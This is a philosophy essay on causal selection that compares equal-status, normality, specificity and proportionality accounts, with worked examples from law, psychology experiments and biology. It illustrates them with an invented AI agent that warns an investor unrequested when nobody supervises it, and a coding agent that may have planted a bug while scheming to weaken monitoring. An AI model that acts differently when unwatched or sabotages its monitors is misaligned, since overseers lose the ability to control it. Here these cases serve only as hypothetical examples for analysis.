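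The other defence is that people may believe something is a cause but avoid saying so. If a driver who has run out of petrol asks for the nearest station, naming one that is closed would be misleading, even if it is the nearest. Similarly, saying that Alex's spraying caused the damage might suggest he did something wrong. Many experiments cannot rule this out, because participants have to name "the primary cause" or choose a single answer.

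Studies that tried to avoid the problem have produced mixed results. Clarke and colleagues asked whether each driver in a collision was "one of the causes", after telling some participants that the collision had many causes. Breaking a traffic rule still affected the answers, although 38% agreed at least slightly that the law-abiding driver was a cause. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. More than 90% of participants chose "both" when he offered it as an answer. Knobe and Fraser separated what a witness should say from what the witness believes, and the rule-breaker came out as more of a cause in the witness's beliefs. That counts against egalitarianism, but the study was very small.

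Bebb and Beebee conclude that the experiments neither refute egalitarianism nor show that it is true. They also argue that an egalitarian concept is worth having, whatever ordinary speakers mean by "cause", because it separates what happened from our rules and interests. A court, for example, may need to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before it decides whether the defendant is culpable. If a company banned unsupervised runs the day after the agent sent its warning, people might become more inclined to blame the lack of supervision, but it would be odd to conclude that the ban had changed what caused the warning.

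### What is wrong with an answer that cites only oxygen

The main objection to the equal-status view is that it admits far too many causes. Suppose Jack promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if Jack had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen had. On this view, her failure to water it is as much a cause of its death as his. U raises the same difficulty because it is an absence. If an engineer left her shift early, her absence was a cause of the agent's warning, and so was the absence of everyone else who could have watched the agent.

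On this view, an investigator who explained a warehouse fire only by saying that the building contained oxygen would have named a real cause. Defenders of the view therefore have to explain what is wrong with that answer without saying that it is false.

Lewis replies that true information can still be useless to the person who asked for it. It may be too slight, already familiar, or about a part of the causal history the person did not ask about. He thinks these faults are not specific to information about causes, and that a description of Melbourne's trams could have any of them. Someone asking about the warehouse fire already knows there was oxygen and wants to know what started it.

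Lewis adds that people often show which information they want by stating a contrast. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would have been part of the history of a trip to the other cities too, so the contrast excludes it from the answer. A contrast with silent compliance excludes S in the same way, as it did on Mackie's account.

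In Part II of *Causes and Explanations* (2008), Halpern and Pearl instead define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that is not known for certain and that would be an actual cause if it were true. Oxygen fails as an explanation of the fire because everybody knows that it was there. But suppose that researchers discover a part of a network that they had never noticed, and that the network produces no output without it. They did not know that this part was working, and its working is an actual cause of the agent's warning, so it satisfies the rough definition. Yet it explains the warning no better than oxygen explains the fire. Lewis's contrast excludes the part whether or not anybody knew about it.

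The reply from the wrong question seems right as far as it goes, but someone who has to fix a system needs more. Suppose a laboratory wants to stop the agent from sending unrequested warnings. In the original run, disabling S, cleaning up the file or having someone watch would each have prevented the warning, and the equal-status view correctly includes all three. But disabling S would stop the agent from working at all, cleaning up one file wouldn't prevent a warning about the next, and supervision would work only while someone was there.

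The laboratory can rank these options once it knows which behaviour it wants to keep. A defender of the view would say that this ranking concerns the laboratory's goals, not what caused the warning. Hitchcock holds that a central purpose of identifying actual causes is to find interventions worth making. If he is right, a list of equal causes gives people less than they want when they ask for the cause.

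Even an accurate list of actual causes can mislead someone trying to repair the system. When the harm and the request are both present, the harm is a cause on the 2005 definition, but removing it alone would not prevent the warning. The pairs in the 2015 definition are more useful here because they identify factors that the laboratory would have to change together. They do not help with the agent that checks for a request first. In that agent, the request is a cause by itself, but without it the harm would trigger the warning instead. Neural networks can contain backup parts that take over in this way, so a repairer needs to know what the system would do after the change as well as what caused the original action.

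The laboratory whose coding agent planted a bug is in a similar position. On Lewis's account, it should look for a part of the causal history that would differ depending on whether the agent was scheming or confused. Suppose it finds that the agent was scheming. The bug depended on both the scheming and the agent's access to the file, so the equal-status view gives no reason to retrain the agent rather than lock the file.

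## The view that the cause is the factor that departs from the normal

A laboratory that must decide whether to retrain its agent or lock a file needs a shorter list of causes than the equal-status view gives it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people already shorten the list in ordinary speech. They single out as causes conditions that are abnormal in the circumstances and free, deliberate human acts, and they treat whatever is usual as background.

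If a hurricane strikes a region that has never had one, people say that the hurricane caused the damage. Where hurricanes come every year, people are more likely to say that the cause was the residents' failure to protect their houses. The damage depends on both factors in each region, and the regions differ only in what is usual there.

Mill took this kind of variation as evidence that we choose causes capriciously. Hart and Honoré thought there was a reason behind it. Oxygen is also present in buildings that do not burn down, so it cannot explain why this building burned when others did not, whereas a dropped cigarette can. A court can also establish as a matter of fact how common oxygen or hurricanes are, without first deciding whom it wants to hold liable.

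If the invented agent's parts nearly always work and its files are nearly always harmless, S is background and H is the cause of the warning. U could be either, depending on how often somebody watches the agent. If the supervisor left the room so that the agent would be free to warn the investor, the principle about deliberate acts might also give her leaving a special claim to be the cause, however often she leaves for other reasons.

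Normality also distinguishes Jack's failure to water his neighbour's plant from the Queen's failure to water it, because only Jack had promised to. *Kolja Ehrenstein's Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences* (Baxter, 2023) reviews a book that favours normality theories on these grounds. Baxter doubts that a theory of causation should exclude far-fetched candidates in advance, because scientists often change their minds about what is far-fetched. This doubt seems stronger for neural networks, where researchers often don't know what a part usually does.

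### Factors that stay constant

Hart and Honoré's point about oxygen also suggests a test that does not mention normality. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick proposed that people consider a set of cases, which the context supplies, and ask how far a factor changes the probability of the effect within it:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{effect} \mid \text{factor}) - P(\text{effect} \mid \text{no factor})$$

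A cause is a factor that makes a noticeable difference within the set of cases being compared. An enabling condition stays constant throughout that set but would make a difference in some wider set, and an irrelevant factor makes no difference in any set. When an aircraft crashes because a component failed, gravity is an enabling condition, since it acts equally on the flights that land safely.

The set of cases serves the same purpose as Mackie's causal field, but Cheng and Novick offered their account as a theory of how people reason, and ran two experiments comparing it with accounts based on normality. Livengood and Rose, in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, list covariation, causal fields, normality and blame among the proposed explanations of ordinary causal judgements.

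Suppose that in one month all the agent's runs produced output and nobody asked for a warning. One file in ten was harmful, eight runs in ten were unsupervised, and whether a file was harmful was unrelated to whether the run was supervised. The agent warned in 80% of the runs on harmful files and in none of the others, so $\Delta P$ for H is 0.8. It warned in 10% of the unsupervised runs and in none of the supervised ones, so $\Delta P$ for U is 0.1. S never varied, which makes it an enabling condition. On this account U is a weak cause, whereas Hart and Honoré would treat it as a background condition because most of the runs were unsupervised.

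### The alternative that comes to mind

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) explain the preference for abnormal factors by how people imagine alternatives. When something abnormal happens, people imagine what would have followed if something normal had happened instead. They seldom imagine an abnormal event in place of a normal one.

Their example is a journal reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The disappointed authors will think about what a more ordinary reviewer would have said, but not about what would have happened if the reviewer had written a pop song about their manuscript. If the normal alternative would have changed the outcome, people call the abnormal factor the cause.

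Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to the factors most worth changing. Sending papers to ordinary reviewers would prevent other rejections, while writing without "and" would help only with this reviewer. The argument is similar when a worker, Lauren, forgets to oil a machine and it breaks down. Her colleague Jane could have oiled it, but the factory assigns Jane other work, and something else might go wrong if she left that work. When Knobe put a case like this to two groups of 35 people, they rated Lauren's part in the breakdown at 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Jane's at 0.37.

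### Ranking the alternatives

H and U play the same role in the agent's rule, so a definition that uses only the rule must treat them alike. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) call this the problem of isomorphism. In one of their examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as a forest burns if lightning strikes or if an arsonist drops a match. When lightning and a match are both present, people accept both as causes of the fire, but most deny that the antidote caused the man to survive.

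Halpern and Hitchcock leave the equations alone and add a ranking of *worlds*, where a world is a complete list of the values of the model's variables. A *witness* for a factor is a world in which the factor is different and the outcome does not occur, and to the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition they add the requirement that

$$s_{\text{witness}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$$

which means that the witness is at least as normal as what actually happened. When several factors meet this requirement, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause. Oxygen fails the test in an ordinary fire because a world without oxygen is less normal than the actual one. It can pass if the fire broke out in a chamber that scientists normally keep free of oxygen.

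For the agent's original run, we assume that its parts normally work, files are normally harmless, and people normally make no request.

| Factor | Witness | Compared with the actual run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | broken part, harmful file, nobody supervising | less normal | not a cause |
| H | working part, harmless file, nobody supervising | more normal | cause |
| U, if somebody usually supervises | working part, harmful file, somebody supervising | more normal | cause |
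| U, if nobody usually supervises | working part, harmful file, somebody supervising | less normal | not a cause |

If somebody usually supervises, both H and U are causes, but one may be better than the other. The witness for H still has an unsupervised run, and the witness for U still has a harmful file. Since each witness has one unusual feature, they are incomparable under Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines unless we have grounds for ranking one feature as more unusual. If harmful files are much rarer than unsupervised runs, the witness for H is more normal, so H is the better cause.

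The ranking can also express disagreements about absences such as U. Someone who thinks absences are never causes ranks doing nothing as more normal than doing something, so a world in which somebody watches the agent cannot serve as a witness. Someone who thinks an absence is a cause only when a person had a duty to act will ask whether anybody was on shift.

A referee objected that, on this account, an event can never be a cause if it is typical and its absence would be atypical, as with S. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective and give all dependence equal standing, but that we use the word "cause" more selectively. Lewis, by contrast, counted actual causation as part of the objective structure.

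### The pens and later experiments

In a much-repeated experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take them too. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants read a statement that one of the two had caused the problem and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Halpern and Hitchcock give the professor's rating as 2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, but 5.2 corresponds to 1.2 on that scale, so their figure appears to be a mistake.

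Bebb and Beebee report that only 18 undergraduates took part in the original experiment. They also list fifteen later studies that found the effect, the latest from 2023, and call it one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment, the professor's rating was 4.05, which is neutral, and the assistant's was 2.51, which indicates disagreement. In a version where professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant did the same thing in both versions.

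People might simply have wanted to blame the professor. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this in a study with 3,422 participants, using cases where there is nobody to blame. In one case, a patient can have a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor sign for it. The hospital forbids this use of the drug, but the doctor signs anyway and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In the other case, a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery, though only the black wire is supposed to. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

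The doctor's 3.9 is still slightly below the midpoint, so participants did not, on average, agree that the decision caused the recovery. Another possible explanation is that some people treat objects as agents. Bebb and Beebee describe suggestive evidence from David Rose, who found that causal judgements about non-living things vary with beliefs such as "the Earth is alive". Livengood and Sytsma argue that the ordinary word "cause" means something close to "responsible". If they are right, participants were largely answering a question about responsibility.

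Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, propose that people sample alternative scenarios at random and draw normal ones more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, use this idea to measure how strongly people will judge something a cause. Suppose that factors $C$ and $A$ both occurred and that the outcome needed both. If $p_C$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities that people imagine each one happening, then

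$$\text{strength}(C) = (1 - p_C) + p_C \, p_A$$

The first term covers scenarios in which people imagine that $C$ is absent and the outcome does not occur. The second covers scenarios in which they imagine that $C$ is present and the outcome occurs, which requires them to imagine $A$ as well.

Let $p$ be 0.2 for an action that breaks a rule and 0.8 for one that does not. The professor then scores 0.96 and the assistant 0.36. If the professor is allowed to take pens, both score 0.84. Breaking the rule therefore raises the professor's score, which Icard and colleagues call *abnormal inflation*, and lowers the assistant's, an effect named in *Causal superseding*. The ratings in the pen case moved in the same directions.

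For the agent, leaving requests aside, each factor's strength is $1 - p$ plus the product of all three probabilities, where $p$ is that factor's own probability. If people imagine harmful files and unsupervised runs as often as they occurred in the month described earlier, and imagine S working 99% of the time, the strengths are 0.98 for H, 0.28 for U and 0.09 for S.

The prediction reverses when either factor would have been enough. The outcome still occurs when we imagine $C$ absent, because the other factor produces it, so the strength of $C$ is $p_C$. An abnormal factor should therefore seem less of a cause. Icard and colleagues found this effect, *abnormal deflation*, in two studies, but Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking does not predict it. If lightning and a match would each have burned the forest, the only witness for either is a world with neither, so the two causes always have the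 same grade.

The formula also implies that breaking a rule matters more when the other person breaks one too. With the same numbers, the professor's violation adds 0.12 to his score if the assistant may take pens and 0.48 if she may not. Knobe, Icard and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a 2019 study with 1,008 participants. An abstract reposted by Ethical Psychology (2021) describes two further experiments that found the same pattern for moral violations, such as stealing a library book, and for malfunctioning machine parts.

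### Whether causes can depend on values

An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it is forbidden. Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine these two senses into a single overall judgement, and *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) likewise takes the Halpern-Hitchcock ranking to cover both. Critics object that causation would then depend on our values. There is evidence that our judgements about causes depend on them. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgements about acts intended to end a pregnancy.

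Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account makes actual causation partly subjective and value-laden, but deny that this is a fault. They argue that saying afterwards which factor caused an outcome is close to assigning responsibility, and that a lawyer who does so has to defend her assumptions about what is normal. They admit that we must be able to identify the norm before we judge the cause, so a rule such as "don't cause problems" is no help.

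Even if we judged what is normal by frequency alone, the judgment would still depend on our interests. As Bebb and Beebee point out, Jane may be away from her desk at lunchtime on only 10% of weekdays but 100% of the days when she has accepted a lunch invitation, so whether her absence today is normal depends on which days we count.

The philosopher James Woodward and Knobe discussed this problem in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, an exchange on The Brains Blog. Knobe imagines Samantha, who has genes for dark skin and lives in a racist society that denies her an education. In that society, she would have been literate with different genes, but most people would refuse to say that her genes caused her illiteracy. Woodward explains this by saying that the connection between her genes and her illiteracy is not *invariant*, because it would disappear if the racism did.

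Knobe asks why people think of that change when they believe it is very unlikely. He proposes that the chance of thinking of a possibility $x$ is roughly proportional to

$$F(x) \, e^{V(x)/t}$$

where $F$ is how frequent people believe $x$ to be, $V$ is how good they think it would be, and $t$ sets how much the value matters. Suppose that people give a society without racism a probability of 1%, and that $V/t$ is 3 for that society and 0 for the racist one. Since $e^3$ is about 20, they will think of the society without racism about 17% of the time.

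Woodward agrees that values influence which background changes people consider, as can the concerns of a particular discipline in science. But he says that whether a connection would survive a given change is an objective question. Whatever anyone thinks about supervision, the harm in the file makes no difference to what the invented agent does when somebody is watching. A person who believes that agents should always have a supervisor will be more likely to think of supervised runs, and so may hesitate to call the harm the cause. Woodward's distinction seems right, and it still allows values to have a large influence on the answer to "why did the agent warn the investor?"

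### What is normal for a trained model

A hospital drug policy or a factory's division of labour provides a fairly clear norm. A trained model has at least three candidate norms: the situations in its training data, the situations in which people usually run it, and the rules its developer has set. U can depart from one of these and not from another. Suppose that nobody supervised the invented agent's training runs, that an engineer watches nine in ten of its runs at the company, and that supervised and unsupervised runs are equally acceptable under the developer's rules.

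| Norm | A supervised run, compared with the actual one | Verdict on U |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | less normal | not a cause |
| Usual deployment | more normal | cause |
| Developer's rules | equally normal | cause, but a weaker one than H |

Even under a single norm, what is normal depends on which cases are counted. If the engineer works only during the day, supervision is normal across all the company's runs but abnormal for those at night. Researchers who ablate part of a network by substituting its average output also have to choose which cases to count, because the average depends on which inputs they include.

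Combining the norms does not settle whether U is a cause either. Halpern and Hitchcock allow two worlds to be incomparable when different kinds of normality conflict. If unsupervised runs are more normal by the standard of the training data, supervised runs are more normal by the standard of deployment, and neither standard takes precedence, then the supervised run is not "at least as normal" as the actual one, and U is not a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe instead use a single overall judgement of normality, which could make U a cause of middling strength.

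Their suggestion that causes are targets for intervention gives some guidance on which norm to use. A company that can change only its staffing has reason to use the deployment norm, while a developer planning the next round of training may care more about what was usual in the last round. The company could then say that the lack of supervision caused the warning, and the developer could deny it. Examining the agent more closely could not settle their disagreement, because the agent follows the same rule under every norm.

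## The view that the cause is the factor that controls which outcome occurs

On the normality view, a company and a developer can name different causes for the same warning, and no fact about the agent determines which of them is right. Many philosophers of biology have looked for a distinction between causes that does not depend on anyone's norms. They point out that some factors only allow an outcome to occur, while others determine which outcome occurs. *Causal control and genetic causation* (Stegmann, 2014) cites several studies that take such distinctions to reflect the causal processes themselves.

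A common example is how a cell makes a protein, which is a chain of amino acids in a particular order. An enzyme, RNA polymerase, copies a stretch of DNA, and other molecules build the chain from the copy. The cell makes no protein if either the DNA or the enzyme is missing, so both pass the but-for test. But a biologist could rewrite the DNA to make the cell build any chain of a given length. Changing the enzyme would affect only whether and how fast the cell makes the protein.

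Some biologists and philosophers deny that this makes DNA special. According to their *causal parity thesis*, genes are among many causes of an organism's development, and none of these causes is privileged. This is much the same as the equal-status view, applied to biology.

### Switches and dials

In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) uses the term *specificity* for the kind of control that DNA has over proteins. A highly specific cause has many possible states, and different states lead to different outcomes. A radio's tuning dial is specific because each position brings in a different station, whereas the on/off switch determines only whether the radio makes any sound. Woodward also uses the term for how close a relationship is to one cause having one effect, but fine-grained control matters more for separating causes from enabling conditions.

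Embryologists already had a similar distinction. In 1968 Howard Holtzer distinguished *instructive* interactions, which determine what develops, from *permissive* ones, which are necessary for development but do not determine its result. For example, a simple signal, such as the presence of one protein, can start the growth of an entire body part. Biologists say that the protein permits the growth and that the cells already contain the instructions.

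In the invented agent, S looks permissive because both warnings and silent compliance require it. H and U look more instructive because they determine which of the two occurs when nobody has asked for a warning.

### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity. Supplementary Online Materials*, propose a way to put a number on specificity. They use *mutual information*, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a factor $X$ and an outcome $Y$, the measure is

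$$I(\hat{X}; Y) = \text{Ent}(Y) - \text{Ent}(Y \mid \hat{X})$$

where $\text{Ent}$, the entropy, is the uncertainty in bits:

$$\text{Ent}(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

The hat on $X$ means that somebody sets the factor by intervention rather than merely observing it. The agent's "harm found" log entry therefore scores 0, although it would look as informative as H to anyone who only watched the runs that produce output. Simoes (2024) similarly cautions about reading ordinary information measures causally, and describes work on interpretable machine learning that builds on Griffiths and colleagues to avoid the problem.

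Suppose nobody asks the agent for a warning, and an experimenter tosses a coin to set each of S, H and U on or off. The agent then produces no output half the time, complies silently three-eighths of the time and warns one-eighth of the time, so the uncertainty about what it will do is 1.41 bits.

If we learn that S is off, no uncertainty remains. If we learn that S is on, the agent has a one-in-four chance of giving a warning, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average is 0.41, so S removes 1 bit of uncertainty.

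If H is on, no output has a probability of one-half, and a warning and silent compliance each have a probability of one-quarter, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If H is off, no output and silent compliance are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 1.25 bits, so learning H removes only 0.16 bits, and learning U removes the same amount.

This result is the reverse of what we wanted, because the factor that only keeps the agent running scores about six times as high as the harm in the file. The ranking changes if the experimenter leaves S on and tosses coins only for H and U.

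| Runs included | Score for S | Score for H | Score for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs without a request | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Runs without a request in which S is working | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

The measure therefore treats S as a mere condition only after someone restricts the comparison to runs that produce output, which means choosing a field in Mackie's sense. It also does not separate H from U in either row. In the second row, knowing both would remove all 0.81 bits of uncertainty, but their separate scores add up to only 0.62. The other 0.19 bits come from the combination of H and U and cannot be credited to either factor.

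DNA scores higher on this measure because a cell can make so many different proteins. A stretch of ten DNA bases, each one of four possible bases, can carry up to 20 bits, while the presence or absence of an enzyme can carry at most 1. The agent has too few possible outcomes for any factor to have that much control.

Suppose the agent's warnings also name the harm. Half of its files are harmless, and the rest show one of four harms with equal frequency. If S is always on and a coin toss still decides whether anyone is supervising, the contents of the file score 0.81 bits and U still scores 0.31. The file scores higher because it also controls what the warning says, whereas the lack of supervision controls only whether the agent sends one. This seems to be the best case for calling the harm the cause and the lack of supervision an enabling condition, but H and U score the same again if we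 ask only why the agent gave a warning *rather than complying silently*.

Calcott's *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* defends a 2017 analysis of a similar difficulty in biology. Suppose a protein is either present or absent, and the cells it acts on are in one of two states. When the protein is present, cells in one state grow into an eye and cells in the other grow into a leg. If the two alternatives are equally likely in each case, the protein scores 1 bit and the state of the cells scores 0.5, even though biologists would call the protein permissive.

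In 2017 he concluded that comparing the specificity of two causes does not capture the distinction, and proposed a hierarchical analysis of how the causes interact. In the example, if we consider only cases where the protein is present, the state of the cells scores 1 bit and the protein scores 0. This is the same step as holding S on in the agent.

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that this analysis relies too heavily on one part of Woodward's account of specificity and that its new measure, "precision", partly repeats another part. Calcott replies that Bourrat confuses the permissive-instructive distinction with others that are not equivalent to it, and that Bourrat gives no good reason to think his own measure captures what interests biologists.

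### Which interventions to count

The coin tosses were only one way of choosing how often each factor is on. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only once we assign a probability to each state of the cause, and different probabilities can change the ranking.

In the month described earlier, one file in ten was harmful and eight runs in ten were unsupervised, so H scores 0.33 bits and U scores 0.03. If eight files in ten had been harmful and one run in ten unsupervised, the scores would have been reversed.

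In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) gives a reason to use actual frequencies. He distinguishes factors that *would* make a difference if they varied from *actual difference makers*, which do vary in some population and account for at least part of the variation in the effect. DNA sequence often varies between organisms, so it is an actual difference maker for many traits. In the agent's month, H and U were actual difference makers and S, which never varied, was not. Cheng and Novick used a similar test to explain how people reason, whereas Waters uses his to identify which causes made a difference in the population.

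The restriction to actual variation also answers an argument for causal parity. Molecules of transfer RNA (tRNA) bring amino acids to the protein being built, and each kind normally carries one particular amino acid. If biologists could change at will which amino acid each kind carried, they could control the protein's sequence through tRNA as finely as through DNA. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* explains that Waters can still set tRNA aside because it usually does not vary between cells or individuals, and so does not account for the differences between their proteins.

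The agent's S could gain control in the same way. Suppose engineers could put S into a faulty state in which the agent complies silently whatever the file shows. If S were working in half the runs and in this faulty state in the other half, and coin tosses still decided H and U, then S, H and U would each score 0.14 bits. Waters could reply that nobody put S into that state during the month in question. This matters to a researcher who can set a network's activations to any value, because an artificial setting may give a part control that it never has in ordinary use.

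Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that researchers may sometimes be right to concentrate on genes, but denies that Waters's account defeats the parity thesis. Other parts of the cell vary too, and splicing enzymes, which cut and rejoin the copy of a gene before the cell reads it, can also be actual difference makers. Waters answers that DNA is more specific than these enzymes, which means he needs both tests, actual difference making and specificity.

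*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues that some objections to Waters do not apply to his view. It also discusses Marcel Weber's proposal to rely on what is biologically normal, so that changes to a cell that do not occur in normal biology would not count in favour of tRNA. This standard is less open to moral disagreement than a hospital's drug policy, but it brings back the idea of normality that specificity was supposed to replace.

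The case of Samantha, whose society denies her an education because of her dark skin, raises a harder problem for actual difference-making. On The Brains Blog, Woodward adds that illiteracy in her society would be highly *heritable*, meaning that most of the variation in it is associated with genetic variation. The genes would therefore be actual difference makers there, but the racism that most people would blame would not, because it does not vary within the society. Racism becomes an actual difference maker if we also include societies without it.

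Defenders of the measure can say that choosing a population is part of asking a clear question, and that the answer is then a matter of fact. This seems right. Waters's approach also has an advantage over Mackie's field, since anyone can check how often a factor varied in the population. But specificity is no help in choosing the population.

### Red rather than scarlet

We can also identify the right factor but describe it too specifically or too broadly. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees something scarlet and pecks. It would also have pecked at crimson, so "scarlet" is too specific a description of the cause. "Coloured" is too broad, since the pigeon would have ignored something blue. Red is the *proportional* cause, because it includes what made the difference and no unneeded detail. Yablo used the idea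 to defend the view that mental states cause behaviour.

Mutual information alone does not favour red over scarlet. Suppose the pigeon sees a scarlet, crimson, blue or green card, each equally often. Knowing the exact shade removes 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it pecks, and so does knowing only whether the card is red. But the shade has 2 bits of uncertainty, one of which is irrelevant to the pecking. A measure of proportionality therefore has to count irrelevant detail as well as control.

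Many philosophers had called proportionality ill-defined or unhelpful. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) uses information theory to define it precisely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives a medical example. Elliott Sober suggested that individual carcinogens in tobacco smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. But smoking makes a difference to most cases of the disease, and any one carcinogen to only some. So researchers who want to prevent lung cancer try to stop people smoking.

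Under proportionality, an explanation of why the invented agent sent its warning should say that the file showed harm and leave out the font, the file name and the exact wording. Saying that the file described surveillance would be too detailed if evidence of a poisoned river would have had the same effect, while saying only that the file contained text would be too broad.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that Woodward's approach cannot reliably find the right level of explanation. If the better explanation is the one that tells us more about what would have happened in different circumstances, a description of every molecule is usually better than a high-level one. She argues that if we add requirements such as proportionality to avoid this, the approach may lead us to explanations so general that they are almost empty.

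The agent illustrates the second danger. In runs where S is working, the factor that matches the warning perfectly is "either the file showed harm and nobody was supervising, or somebody asked". It has no wasted detail and leaves no uncertainty, so it is more proportional than H or U. But it only repeats the rule, and the laboratory would still want to know which part applied on this occasion. Proportionality helps us choose how finely to describe H, but not whether to choose H or U.

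Woodward also values *stability*, the degree to which a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. The link between Samantha's genes and her illiteracy lacked it. S determines whether the agent produces any output regardless of H, U and R. H affects the agent's behaviour in only one of the eight possible combinations of the other factors, when S is working, nobody is supervising and nobody has asked for a warning. So S has the more stable influence, but H has the more specific one once we leave out the runs without output.

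### The song that came back

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) asked whether silencing part of a brain can distinguish permissive circuits from instructive ones. They worked with rats that had learned to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting a drug that silenced motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in all five rats. Yet in earlier work, rats could still perform the skill 5 to 10 days after researchers permanently destroyed motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues later destroyed motor cortex in one of the rats they had drugged, and ten days afterwards its performance was unaffected.

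The same thing happened in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area the birds need for their courtship song. When the researchers silenced Nif with the drug in five birds, the song broke down into unstructured sounds like those of a young bird starting to learn. The researchers destroyed Nif in five other birds, which sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

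To find out what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording activity in HVC. They destroyed most of it in four of the eleven birds. HVC activity fell sharply at first, and some of the songs in the next few hours were badly degraded, but by the second day the song had reliably returned to its earlier form. In a computer model, HVC neurons that had lost their usual input often failed to fire, and the song recovered once they adjusted their sensitivity. The experiment cannot rule out other mechanisms, but the birds' songs slowed down and broke off early, as the model predicted.

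Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif and motor cortex are permissive for these skills. They call a circuit permissive if a behaviour immediately requires its activity but gets no essential information from it. An instructive circuit supplies information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. Silencing Nif disrupted the song because HVC could not work normally after suddenly losing its input, even though HVC did not need information from Nif about what to sing.

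The but-for test therefore gives different answers at different times. The song depends on Nif on the first day but no longer does by the third. A scientist who silenced Nif only briefly could easily conclude that it stored part of the song.

Recovery is imperfect evidence of a permissive role, though. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that other circuits may take over the work of an area that was originally instructive. Animals may also relearn a task or find another way to do it. Otchy and colleagues made relearning less likely by choosing skills that the animals could not practise during recovery, and each animal still regained its own form of the skill.

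A lack of recovery does not prove that a part is instructive either. The invented agent never recovers from losing S, since its rule is fixed, but S still carries no information about whether to warn or comply. Most language models also do not recover unless somebody trains them further, so researchers would need another sign that a part is permissive.

### The case of the trigger

When a man shoots somebody, the direction of the gun has fine-grained control over where the bullet goes, while the trigger has only two relevant states, pulled or not. Yet we would say pulling the trigger caused the death, and it would be strange to call it merely an enabling condition. The short-circuit in Mackie's house fire raises the same problem for this view, since the furniture and the wind may have had much finer control over how the house burned.

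The conflict may come partly from the choice of examples. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), philosophers usually defend features such as specificity by collecting admired scientific explanations and looking for what their causes have in common. Protein synthesis makes specificity look important, but fires and shootings would probably make triggers look important.

One reply is that specificity was never meant to be a test for being a cause. Woodward treats it as one way causal relationships differ, so he can accept that a trigger is a cause with low specificity. This avoids the counterexample, but it also means low specificity does not make something an enabling condition.

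Another reply is to describe the outcome more carefully. The trigger may completely control whether the gun fired. Once we take it as given that the gun fired, the trigger no longer varies, and the direction of the gun matters to who was hit. Waters could add that the gun was loaded all day, but the man pulled the trigger only once. These replies give sensible answers, but they require choosing an outcome or a population, as we had to do before S scored 0.

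Specificity is still useful to a laboratory deciding how to repair its coding agent. Access to the file permitted every edit the agent could have made, including harmless ones, so removing access would also prevent useful work. A better target is the process that led the agent to write a bug rather than a correct change, whether that process was scheming or confusion. Unlike the equal-status view, specificity gives the laboratory a reason to examine that process before removing access, although it does not identify which of the two the process was.

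## The view that the aim explains the action and the mechanism only makes it possible

Whether the laboratory's coding agent was scheming or confused depends on its aim. A scheming agent would have written the bug to weaken the monitoring, whereas a confused one would have been trying to write correct code. According to a view much older than Mackie's or Mill's, the aim explains the action, and the mechanism that carries it out is only an enabling condition.

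### Socrates in prison

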